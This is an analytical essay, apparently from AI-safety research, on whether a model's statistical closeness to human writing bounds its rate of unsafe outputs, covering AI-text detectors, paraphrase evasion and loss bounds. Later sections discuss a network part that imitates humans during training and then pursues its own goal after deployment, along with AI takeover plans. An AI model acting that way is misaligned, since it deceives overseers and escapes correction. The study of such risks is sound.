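Short texts give weaker bounds. Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words, and in the worst combination of genre and model, Pangram's AUROC fell to 0.963 and GPTZero's to 0.778. These scores give lower bounds of 0.73 and 0.33 on the total variation distance, but each is based on few texts, since there were only 160 human passages of this length across all genres. Schnell notes that adding text never makes the best possible detector worse, but may not make it better.

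A detector's score also depends on how the user prompts the model or edits its output. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated scientific authors, Pangram missed 16 of its 33 passages, and the lower bound fell to about 0.52, with a margin of roughly 0.17. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero then missed about half of the passages or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. This again suggests that GPTZero missed them more because of its own weakness than because of the texts.

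All these bounds apply to the collections the evaluators compared, which are not quite P_H and P_M for the same prompts. In the style-imitation test, Epoch AI let the models choose their own subjects, so a detector might have benefited from differences in subject. Jabarian and Imas come closer to a fair comparison because they matched the content of each passage, but their human writers had not answered the prompt that the models received.

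### Which humans and which prompts

Human writing has no single distribution, so Schnell uses a family of distributions. He does the same for AI writing, which varies with the model's version, its instructions, its sampling settings and any later editing. A test result describes how a detector performs on the particular pair of distributions used in the test.

Schnell illustrates this with two studies whose results differ, but which he considers compatible because they tested different detectors on different populations. In a 2023 experiment, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of essays by non-native writers. The average rate of "AI" labels fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, so real AI involvement made the essays look more human. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American university admissions test. These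 detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports the results of running two detectors, an open version of Pangram and Binoculars-Falcon, on 1.77 million ordinary English web pages from before 2022. The detectors had 5,278 flagged pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. For independent mistakes to overlap this often, at least one detector must have flagged about 5.5% of the pages or more. That is far above the false-positive rates in the table, though part of the difference may be because the open detectors are less accurate than the commercial ones.

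Real-world data often provide only one of the two error rates needed for a lower bound on TV. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) finds very low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before the release of ChatGPT. For later essays, nobody knows which applicants used AI, so nobody can calculate what share of AI-written essays the detectors missed. A low false-positive rate alone implies nothing about TV, since a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero.

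The model distribution also depends on the definition of "AI-generated". *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends building and testing detectors for a specific use, because a detector that does well on common benchmarks may fail under a university's or a conference's rules. Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI prose if a language model has edited it at all, and in one of their datasets the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 81.3% of the texts with human ideas and AI prose, compared with 97.3% of those with AI ideas and AI prose. The lower bound on the total variation distance is therefore about 0.81 for the edited texts.

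A teacher who wants one detector for every student will have the most difficulty where the human and AI distributions are closest together. The safety argument, by contrast, needs a small distance for every kind of prompt the system will receive, so the prompts on which the system is furthest from people matter most. The average distance over many prompts can be small even when the distance on some of them is large.

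Individual people can also be far from the population they belong to. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the text of 15,136 confidential peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Without a list of candidates or access to the web, it named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. This gives a detector for each reviewer, which flags a review when the model names that person. On average, weighting reviewers by how many reviews they wrote, a detector flags 55% of its reviewer's reviews and hardly any of the others. The average distance between one reviewer and the rest is therefore at least about 0.55. Some of that distance comes from subject matter, since the reviewers read different papers. Still, a typical reviewer would fail a test that required a distance of at most 0.01 from reviewers in general.

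## What a large distance says about unsafe outputs

For some models, the accuracy of the best detectors implies a total variation distance from human prose above 0.9. The event inequality still holds at such distances, but it barely limits the probability of an unsafe output. If the distance is 1, the upper bound becomes P_M(U) ≤ P_H(U) + 1, which every model satisfies because no probability exceeds 1.

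### A harmless mark and a harmful model

Suppose a model copies the trusted humans of the running example exactly, but ends every output with the line "Written by an AI", which no human writes. A detector that looks for this line is always right, so TV is 1. The line doesn't make any answer more dangerous, so the model produces an unsafe output as often as the humans do, once in a billion outputs.

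Suppose another model produces only unsafe outputs, in the same proportions as humans' unsafe outputs. A detector that labels unsafe outputs "AI" correctly labels everything this model writes and mislabels one human output in a billion, so TV is 1 − 10⁻⁹. This model is therefore slightly closer to the human distribution than the harmless model is.

The probability of an unsafe output can also take any value between these extremes. If a model adds the line to all its outputs, TV is 1 regardless of how many of them are unsafe.

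Developers sometimes mark a model's outputs deliberately with a watermark. If the watermark only affects the choice between equally suitable words, it raises TV without changing the unsafe rate. Other marks are by-products of training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on ten essay topics. The base version, which had only learned to predict text, used four em dashes in 8,186 words, while the version tuned to follow instructions used none in 9,241. Four dashes are a small sample, but they illustrate how further training can change a feature that detectors might use and that is unrelated to safety.

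### The safe and unsafe parts of the distance

Since TV is half the sum of the differences over all outputs, it splits into a part from outputs in U and a part from all the others:

TV = ½ Σ(x in U) |P_M(x) − P_H(x)| + ½ Σ(x not in U) |P_M(x) − P_H(x)|

The table gives this split for the two models from the disk example, where humans never wipe the disk, and for three models in the running example, where P_H(U) = 10⁻⁹.

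| Model | P_M(U) | Unsafe part | Safe part | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk example, Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Disk example, Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exact copy with a mark | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Marked model, unsafe 1% of the time | 0.01 | about 0.005 | about 0.995 | 1 |
| Always unsafe | 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 1 − 10⁻⁹ |

Even for a model that always produces unsafe outputs, those outputs account for only half of the total variation distance, because the probability the model adds to them has to come from safe outputs.

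The unsafe part of the distance would give the probability of an unsafe output almost exactly, because P_M(U) differs from twice that part by at most P_H(U), which is one in a billion in the running example. But a detector's score depends on the safe and unsafe parts together. The rule "look for the last line" gives the same true-positive rate, false-positive rate and ROC curve for the exact copy as for the marked model that is unsafe 1% of the time. In the disk example, reading the flagged outputs would quickly reveal the orders to wipe the disk, because the best detector for Model 1 flags nothing else. Reading them would help little with a marked model, because the detector flags every output and the reader has to search through all of them.

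If the system's unsafe rate exceeds the human rate by g, then TV and an ideal detector's advantage are both at least g. For example, if a model gives unsafe answers to 3% of a set of prompts and humans almost never do, an ideal detector for those prompts has an advantage of at least about 0.03. A real detector may miss the difference, and the bound is weak for rare events. A model that is unsafe once in a million outputs is unsafe a thousand times as often as the humans in the running example, yet the ideal detector's advantage may be only about one in a million. A large TV also does not imply a higher unsafe rate, as the marked copy shows.

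### Applying one transformation to both sources

If harmless style accounts for most of the distance, an evaluator might try to remove the style and measure what is left. The data-processing inequality makes this a sensible thing to try. It states that applying the same transformation T to both sources can't increase the distance between them:

TV(T(P_H), T(P_M)) ≤ TV(P_H, P_M)

T(P_H) and T(P_M) are the distributions of the human and model outputs after the transformation T. The transformation could be a translation into Chinese, a paraphrase by another language model, or a record of which action the answer recommends.

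Suppose a detector has an advantage of 0.3 on translated texts. Anyone could then get the same advantage on the original texts by translating them before running the detector, so the best detector for the originals must have an advantage of at least 0.3. The argument also covers random transformations, such as a paraphrase that comes out differently each time, provided the random choices do not depend on who wrote the text.

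The inequality applies only when both sources' texts are processed in the same way. Paraphrasing only the model's texts can raise or lower the distance. Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased AI passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one detector's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252. This is worse than guessing, because the detector now usually rated a paraphrased AI text as more human than a human-written one. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.748. By the formula that links AUROC to TV, the distance between the paraphrased and human texts was therefore still at least 0.29, ignoring sampling error.

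### A test that removes style

A test based on the inequality has four steps:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the human population and from the model.
2. Apply the same transformation to every answer, without using any information about its source.
3. Train a new detector on the transformed answers, since a detector trained on the originals may look for features that are gone.
4. Measure the new detector's advantage on answers that it has not seen.

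The transformation should discard style but still allow someone to tell whether the original output was unsafe. If it does, the gap on U is at most the distance that remains:

|P_M(U) − P_H(U)| ≤ TV(T(P_H), T(P_M))

For the marked copy, a rule that deletes the last line of the model's outputs wherever that line occurs leaves the human outputs unchanged and reduces the distance from 1 to 0. The upper bound on P_M(U) then falls from 1 to 10⁻⁹, which is the true value. Removing style can therefore make an uninformative bound exact. But with real text, the evaluator must estimate the remaining distance with an imperfect detector, which gives only a lower bound on that distance.

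A large advantage after the transformation shows that some difference remains, but that difference may be harmless. If the transformation reduces each answer in the disk example to the recommended action, Model 1 and Model 2 both remain at a distance of 0.1 from the human administrators. The most drastic transformation records only whether the output is unsafe, so the remaining distance is exactly the gap on U. But the test then amounts to counting unsafe outputs, which takes billions of outputs if only one in a billion is unsafe.

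The transformation may also erase the harmful difference. A paraphrase that changes "5 milligrams" to "0.5 milligrams" adds only two characters but may turn a fatal dose into a safe one. A summary may leave out the one dangerous step in a long set of instructions. Sadasivan and colleagues found that question-answering accuracy stayed between 95.5% and 97% through five rounds of paraphrasing, compared with 97% before. But when people rated how well the paraphrases preserved the content, only 70% of the paraphrases from DIPPER, a program built for paraphrasing, scored at least four out of five, compared with 83% of those from Llama 2. A test for rare unsafe outputs would need a far more reliable rewriter.

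A rewriter can change what a text suggests about its author. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers that guess an author's traits from a text. After language models rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often inferred that the authors had strong moral concerns (a shift of 0.61 standard deviations) and were older (1.09). If rewriting makes both reckless and careful authors sound more conscientious, comparing rewritten texts may hide the recklessness.

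### Which features give model text away

Several recent experiments have used simple classifiers with features a person can understand. These classifiers are less accurate than the best commercial detectors, but they reveal more about the differences.

Vocabulary is the most reliable clue. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts by eight open models. The texts were encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and stories. On average, the model texts' vocabulary was two standard deviations more varied than the human texts', and their word use was one standard deviation more even. A classifier that adds up the features with learned weights was right 91.7% of the time on an equal mix of human and model texts, which implies a TV of at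 least 0.83. It was much less accurate on some models. Its accuracy was 79.5% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, which implies a TV of at least 0.59, and 78.6% on GPT-5.4-mini.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, used 284 linguistic features to detect text from 30 models across ten kinds of text. Each model continued a human text from its first 30 words. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.969 on the kinds of text and models it was trained on, and 0.883 on four new kinds of text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These AUROCs imply total variation distances of at least 0.75 and 0.52. On the new texts, a classifier using only three measures of vocabulary richness had a macro-F1 score (an average of its performance on human and on AI text) of 89.4%, compared with 81.1% using all 284 features. Many of the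 other features evidently reflected the particular models and subjects in the training data.

AI and human text also differ in grammar. The linguist Douglas Biber listed constructions whose frequencies vary between kinds of writing. Using only these frequencies, a classifier in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) identified whether statistics reports were by students, experts or language models with 99.46% accuracy. The students wrote their reports before such models were in use, and the classifier labelled none of those in the test set as AI text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.9 for every kind of text tested, which implies a distance of at least 0.55. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the door open",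 two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations, such as "implementation" for "implement", up to twice as often.

None of these features is obviously connected to U. An administrator's answer can have a rich vocabulary and many participial clauses whether it recommends compressing the logs or wiping the disk.

Some differences between human and AI writing go beyond style. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, inferred premises from 10,272 published short stories and had five language models write a story from each premise. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered the same questions about every story's plot, characters and structure. A classifier using the answers to 257 questions that excluded style separated human from AI stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2%. Adding style questions raised this to 96.0%, and a classifier given the text itself reached 99.9%.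 Gemini had access to the prose when it answered the questions, so style may have influenced some answers.

The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. The protagonist was morally ambivalent in 38% of the AI stories and 59% of the human ones. These are differences in content, but a tidy plot or a virtuous hero doesn't make a story unsafe.

### How much survives rewriting

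The most direct evidence about rewriting comes from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a response, using 10,000 responses from each model, and tested it on 1,000 others. They then applied several transformations to all five models' responses and trained a new classifier for each transformation. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

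| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning plays a larger role than the exact choice of words. That is plausible, but a paraphrase or translation also keeps much of a response's length, order and level of detail. The classifier may have recognised ChatGPT's long explanations and Claude's short ones, which most people would count as style. So a detector can tell paraphrased responses apart even when the models give the same advice.

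The experiment with words in random order shows both weaknesses of the test. "Ask the owner, do not wipe the disk" and "wipe the disk, do not ask the owner" contain the same words, so no detector could tell the safe advice from the unsafe advice after shuffling. The classifier still identified the right model nearly nine times in ten.

These accuracies do not measure how much of the distance between models and humans would survive. *StoryScope* includes humans, and the signal was robust there too. Russell and colleagues had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and other habits of AI writing. The classifier based on narrative choices scored 95.5% before the edits and 93.9% after. However, the data-processing inequality does not apply to these edits, because Gemini edited only the AI stories.

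AI-edited text also has its own style. When Shan and colleagues had models edit human texts, the proportion of content words fell sharply, a change that helps little in detecting text written entirely by AI. Their classifier separated the edited texts from fully AI-written ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and from the human originals with an AUROC of 0.80. An evaluator who uses a model to rewrite only the human texts would therefore introduce new differences without making those texts resemble the model's own writing.

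### Detectability as evidence of poor imitation

If TV is above 0.9, the argument from imitation fails at its second step, which claims that P_M is close to P_H. The conclusion could still be true, since a copy of a careful human with a detectable mark added would be as careful as the human. But detectability might be a reason to expect unsafe behaviour.

Every human text that a model learns from contains information about vocabulary and grammar, but very few show how people behave when a catastrophe is possible. If a model fails to match people on features that appear in every paragraph, there is less reason to trust it to match them on decisions it has hardly ever seen. Models fail to match people even when asked to imitate them. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, and each model's imitations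 formed their own cluster on a two-dimensional map of the reviews. Such maps are better at showing which texts are similar than how far apart the groups are, but separate clusters would be surprising if the imitation were perfect.

However, a model's style can differ from people's even when its decisions don't, and vice versa. Developers train assistants to write in a way that users like, so an assistant's style may differ from people's because the training worked. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares models with human writing on dimensions such as how narrative or informal a text is. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which summarises that work, reports that base models generally matched human style better than instruction-tuned ones. But developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during instruction tuning. The version that writes more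 like a person may therefore be the more dangerous one, although these comparisons did not measure safety.

Style is also easy to change. A classifier could tell apart the responses of two base models, Llama and Gemma, with 96.5% accuracy. After Sun and colleagues trained both models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy fell to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Russell and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to mimic human style reduced the detection rate for its creative writing from 97% to 3%. Neither result is evidence that the models' decisions became more human.

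For today's assistants, detectability is weak evidence of how often outputs are unsafe. Detectors would recognise most of an assistant's prose whether its unsafe rate was one in a billion or one in a thousand, so recognising it hardly changes the odds between the two. Detectability is more informative about a system trained only to imitate people, because nobody intended its outputs to differ from theirs. It is more informative still if a detector can recognise the system from its decisions alone, in situations where some of the options are dangerous.

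## What a small distance guarantees about unsafe outputs

Suppose an evaluator somehow knows that the total variation distance between a system and the trusted humans is at most δ. A low detector score couldn't prove this, so the supposition is generous to the argument from imitation. No event has a gap wider than the distance, so the additive guarantee holds:

P_M(U) ≤ P_H(U) + δ

For a rare event, this ceiling is far above the human rate unless δ is tiny too.

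### A model that reaches the ceiling

No proof can lower this ceiling without further assumptions, because some models reach it. Imagine a system that draws a random number before each answer. With probability 1 − δ it answers as the trusted humans would, and with probability δ it gives an unsafe answer:

P_M = (1 − δ) × P_H + δ × Q

Q is any distribution that puts all its probability on U. For every event A, the gap between P_M(A) and P_H(A) is δ times the gap between Q(A) and P_H(A). It is therefore never wider than δ, and TV is at most δ. The unsafe rate is:

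P_M(U) = (1 − δ) × P_H(U) + δ

This is only δ × P_H(U) below the ceiling, or 10⁻¹¹ in the running example. A model that adds δ to the probability of U and takes all of it from safe outputs reaches the ceiling exactly.

With δ = 0.01 and P_H(U) = 10⁻⁹, about one in a hundred of the mixture's outputs is unsafe, ten million times the human rate. Given 1,000 outputs from each source, the best detector would correctly attribute about ten unsafe outputs to the mixture and label everything else "human", so it would be right only 50.5% of the time.

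This model would be easy to catch by reading its outputs. Someone who read 300 would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer. The table compares the two approaches for several limits on P_M(U). The fourth column gives the number of outputs needed to measure a detector's advantage to within δ, if the detector labels about half of all outputs "AI". The last column gives the number of model outputs that an evaluator would have to read, without finding an unsafe one, to be 95% confident that the limit holds.

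| Limit on P_M(U) | Largest δ allowed | Best detector's accuracy | Outputs to measure the advantage | Outputs to read for U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.01 | 50.5% | 38,400 | 300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁴ | 50.005% | 384 million | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ | 50.00005% | 3.8 trillion | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 50.00000045% | 47,000 trillion | 300 million |

Even a limit of 10⁻⁸, ten times the human rate, requires a distance so small that the best detector would give less than one more correct answer per hundred million than guessing. Checking outputs for members of U takes far less data than measuring the distance, because the number of outputs needed grows with the inverse of the limit rather than the inverse of its square. Evaluators who can recognise every unsafe output therefore do better to count them. A bound on TV is more useful for harms that nobody has listed or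 would recognise, but for rare harms the required δ is too small to measure.

### From probabilities to losses

Unsafe outputs differ in how much damage they do. Let L(x) be the loss that output x causes, with zero for a harmless output. The difference between the model's expected loss and the humans' is:

E_M[loss] − E_H[loss] = Σ L(x) × (P_M(x) − P_H(x))

Outputs that the model produces less often than humans do contribute zero or less, so leaving them out cannot make the sum smaller. On the remaining outputs, the differences in probability add up to TV. Each is multiplied by at most the largest possible loss, so:

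E_M[loss] ≤ E_H[loss] + δ × (largest loss)

The bound on P_M(U) is the special case in which every unsafe output has a loss of 1 and every other output has a loss of 0.

Suppose an online shop's assistant can issue refunds of up to $200. If the assistant is within 0.01 of the shop's human staff in total variation distance, its mistakes cost at most $2 more per conversation on average, and the shop may save more than that in wages. If a system can wipe a hospital's records and cause $50 million of damage, the same distance allows up to $500,000 more in expected damage per output. If the possible loss has no limit, a small distance does not limit the extra expected loss.

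Guarantees in neighbouring fields have the same weakness. *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, a post about systems that learn while they act, notes that standard methods often have regret (shortfall from the best achievable result) proportional to the gap between the best and worst possible utilities. A single possible catastrophe can make that gap very large. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda object that earlier guarantees for imitation learners also depend on a bounded loss.

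### Recoverable and irrecoverable errors

Whether people can undo an error matters as much as the immediate harm it does. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. Developers can then keep retraining the system on its recent decisions and correct its mistakes before they add up to something irreversible.

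In Christiano's formal version, ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can change the expected utility, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall relative to an aligned system, over T decisions, to at most a constant times ρ × k × √T. He points out that this bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage a system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

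The largest loss in the additive bound should be measured the same way as ρ, including the output's consequences. Deleting a file does little harm if there is a backup, but deleting the backup as well may put the company out of business. The low-stakes condition also fails if an AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people, because people then lose the means to correct it.

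An additive guarantee is enough when δ times the largest loss is acceptable and people notice errors in time to repair them. They also have to measure the losses correctly. Christiano warns that a world with many safeguards against sudden change could still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people do not understand. A reviewer who scored each of these steps as harmless would greatly underestimate the largest loss.

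The guarantee is not enough for catastrophes, which *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines as events so bad that we are unwilling to let them happen even once. Christiano's example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He scores a learning system separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs. Each episode's reward lies between 0 and 1. If a catastrophe only earned a reward of 0, causing one in every hundred episodes would lower a system's average reward by at most 0.01, and a slight improvement in its ordinary work could offset the loss.

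Christiano suggests lowering the probability of catastrophe by searching for situations in which the system fails and adding them to its training with a reward of −1. A complete search would take exponentially long, so in practice a second AI would have to look for the failures. He doubts this would work on its own.

A very capable system may have many ways to cause an irrecoverable catastrophe. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Ziegler argues that a very intelligent system with any ability to influence the world could probably cause one in a small number of actions, if it wanted to. He concludes that training has to produce a system that gets things right every time, or very close to it. A δ of 0.01 falls far short of that standard.

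### How often people act unsafely

The additive guarantee adds the TV distance to P_H(U), which is above zero because people sometimes act unsafely. Even an exact copy of the human distribution, with a TV distance of zero, produces unsafe outputs as often as people do. Christiano sets a stricter standard in *Learning with catastrophes* by comparing the learner with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

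The human rate depends partly on whether U includes harm caused by bad luck. A doctor may prescribe the right drug, and the patient may still die of an unforeseeable reaction. Christiano counts a record of events as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a plausible situation. As a reader commented on his essay, this matters because a judge who looks only at outcomes will find a catastrophe in some environments whatever the agent does. If U includes outcomes like the patient's death, P_H(U) will be far above one in a billion, even for the most careful humans.

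A few people can also account for almost the whole rate of unsafe outputs. Suppose one person in a million gives an unsafe answer once in every thousand outputs, and nobody else ever does. If everyone writes equally often, P_H(U) is 10⁻⁹. Leaving those people out of the reference population reduces the rate to zero. If they instead make up 1% of the population, the rate is 10,000 times as high, at 10⁻⁵. Yet the total variation distance between the original population and this more dangerous one is at most 0.01. An evaluator who tolerates a distance of 0.01 could therefore mistake a copy of the more dangerous population for a copy of the original.

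An evaluator would also have to examine about three billion human outputs, and find no unsafe one, to be 95% confident that P_H(U) is no higher than one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Producing that many outputs would take 10,000 people two and a half years, if each produced one a minute in eight-hour shifts, 250 days a year, and somebody would have to judge every output. People who know they are being recorded may be more careful than usual, which would make the measured rate too low.

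With δ = 0.01, uncertainty about the human rate P_H(U) hardly matters. Finding no unsafe output among three million human outputs would show that P_H(U) is at most about 10⁻⁶, and the upper bound on P_M(U) would be 0.010001 instead of 0.010000001. A precise estimate of P_H(U) is necessary only if δ is also tiny.

However, the human rate could make up most of the bound on prompts that give the system unusual power. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on preventing advanced systems from going rogue, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI could actually succeed in going rogue. A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of the imitation approach, raises the concern that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would not be either. If one person in a hundred would misuse the power, P_H(U) would be 0.01 on those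 prompts, and a perfect imitator would misuse it just as often.

### Where a model's errors fall

In the mixture that reaches the ceiling, all the added probability goes to unsafe outputs. Defenders of the imitation argument can reply that there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a model. An imitator makes errors because its data and capacity are limited, and most of these errors should be harmless oddities of style or content. Even Krueger, who warns against imitation, allows in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that mistakes in imitating a human may be relatively harmless.

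How harmless they have to be follows from the same sums. On the outputs that the model produces more often than humans do, the excess probabilities add up to TV. Let s be the share of this excess that falls on unsafe outputs. The model may also produce some unsafe outputs less often than humans do, which can only lower its unsafe rate. So:

P_M(U) ≤ P_H(U) + s × δ

The table gives the resulting ceilings for δ = 0.01 and P_H(U) = 10⁻⁹.

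| Unsafe share of the excess, s | Ceiling on P_M(U) | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 |

For their reply to hold, the defenders must therefore assume more than that most errors are harmless. If 99.9% of the excess falls on safe outputs, the model may still produce unsafe outputs 10,000 times as often as the humans do. P_M(U) stays below 10⁻⁸ only if at most about one part in 1.1 million of the excess falls on U. For the model to stay near the human rate, its errors must fall on U about as rarely as human outputs do.

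An evaluator cannot confirm this assumption from TV. In the disk example, both models have a TV of 0.1, but s is 1 for the model that wipes the disk and 0 for the model that compresses the logs too often. Testing the assumption directly is no easier than counting unsafe outputs. The evaluator would have to inspect about 3.3 million examples of the excess. Because the excess makes up one output in a hundred, the model would have to produce about 330 million outputs, and the evaluator would also need a way to pick out the excess.

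Defenders therefore have to argue from how imitators learn. Complexity helps their case for the most extreme harms, because a working plan to take over the world is long and intricate, and an imitator is very unlikely to write one by accident. Cohen and Hutter make a similar point against a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator starts to treat its own recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story. They argue that a human author can describe a character taking over a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one, so an imitator of that author wouldn't produce such a plan either.

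This defence does not cover short, simple unsafe outputs. For example, leaving out the word "not" can turn a warning against wiping the disk into an instruction to wipe it. When a small slip separates a safe answer from a disastrous one, ordinary errors could land in U much more often than once in a million.

Errors might also concentrate on U for systematic reasons. Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or who wants only a limited amount of something. An imitator might learn the same planning process without the limit. Its choices would match the person's wherever the limit makes no difference, so the distance could be small. The choices would differ when much more planning or power was available, possibly in dangerous ways.

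Cohen and Hutter discuss two other arguments in which an imitator's rare errors serve a goal:

- An argument they attribute to Christiano is that a good predictor has to consider many possible explanations of its data. In some of them, intelligent beings outside our world are broadcasting the data, and they plan to insert a few well-timed mistakes that would give them control. Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor could explain the same data more simply by leaving the beings out. They note that Christiano considers his own argument only possibly correct for the systems we will build.
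- They adapt another argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. A part of the network with its own goal might imitate humans during training, so that training does not change it, and pursue the goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network's training gives this part no reason to believe in a world that continues after the next update. They add that its only useful job during training is to approve the imitation, which a fixed "yes" could do equally well, so further training should wear it away. They concede that this last point is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

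These replies are reasons to think an imitator is less likely to hide a harmful goal, but they do not justify a figure as low as one in a million. Suppose someone is 99% convinced by them and assigns a 1% probability to the model's entire excess falling on U. With δ = 0.01, that possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ to the probability of an unsafe output, which is 100,000 times the human rate. The defenders' conclusion may well be right, but one would have to be almost certain of it to rely on it for an event this rare.

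The assumption is harder to defend for a system that developers have also trained with reinforcement learning. Cohen and colleagues write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the resulting behaviour can be very bad if the reward differs, even rarely, from what the designers want. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards outputs that earn more reward. If some unsafe outputs earn a high reward by mistake, much of the added probability could fall on them, even while the total variation distance stays small.

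## From one output to long tasks, many uses and chosen prompts

Every total variation distance refers to a unit of observation, such as a token, an answer, a conversation or everything a system writes in a year. The distance for a long unit is at least as large as the distance for any of its parts, because applying the same transformation to both sources, such as discarding everything except that part, can't increase the distance. It can also be much larger. If a model's choice of the next token is always within 0.001 of a human's, whatever the text so far, a 500-token answer can still be at a distance of 0.39 from human answers, and a 5,000-token conversation at a distance of 0.99 from human conversations. The additive guarantee therefore holds only if δ and U refer to the same unit. A δ measured on single answers doesn't give the same guarantee for whole conversations.

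### How the distance grows with the number of outputs

Suppose someone collects n independent outputs from each source, and the distance for a single output is δ. The two distributions share an overlap of 1 − δ, so one can draw human and model outputs in pairs that are identical with probability 1 − δ, while each output still has the right distribution. All n pairs are then identical with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. An event can happen in one list and not in the other only if at least one pair differs, so:

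TV for n outputs ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ

*Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on disordered magnets, proves the simpler bound nδ with the same kind of pairing. The chance that at least one pair differs is at most the sum of each pair's chance of differing. The argument also works for tokens or messages that depend on earlier ones, provided the distance for the next one is at most δ after every possible history.

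The distance is exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ if all the model's excess probability falls on outputs that humans never produce. One such output is then enough to identify the model, and the chance that n model outputs contain none is (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.01 and n = 300, the distance is 0.95.

It grows much more slowly if the difference lies in common outputs. Suppose people answer "yes" to a question 50% of the time and a model does so 51% of the time. No single answer reveals much, so a detector has to count the yeses. The expected gap between the two counts grows in proportion to n, but the random variation in each count grows with √n, so the gap stands out only gradually. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers both cases. If the two sources produce some output with probabilities p and q, and there is only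 one alternative, the distance for n outputs is within a constant factor of the smallest of these three numbers:

1, n|p − q|, √n |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))

If humans never produce the output and the model rarely does, n|p − q| is the smallest until it reaches about one half, at which point the distance is about 0.4. If humans and the model each produce it about half the time, the expression with √n is the smallest until it reaches one. The table shows the distances for δ = 0.01. The last column uses a bell-curve approximation to the counts.

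| Outputs from one source | Difference on outputs humans never produce | Difference between 50% and 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | more than 0.999 | 0.25 |
| 38,400 | 1 (almost exactly) | 0.95 |

δ alone doesn't determine which column applies. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved that the distance for n outputs is at least about 0.18 × √n × δ until √n × δ reaches one. He also proved that upper and lower bounds based only on the single-output distances must have a gap between them that grows like √n in the worst case.

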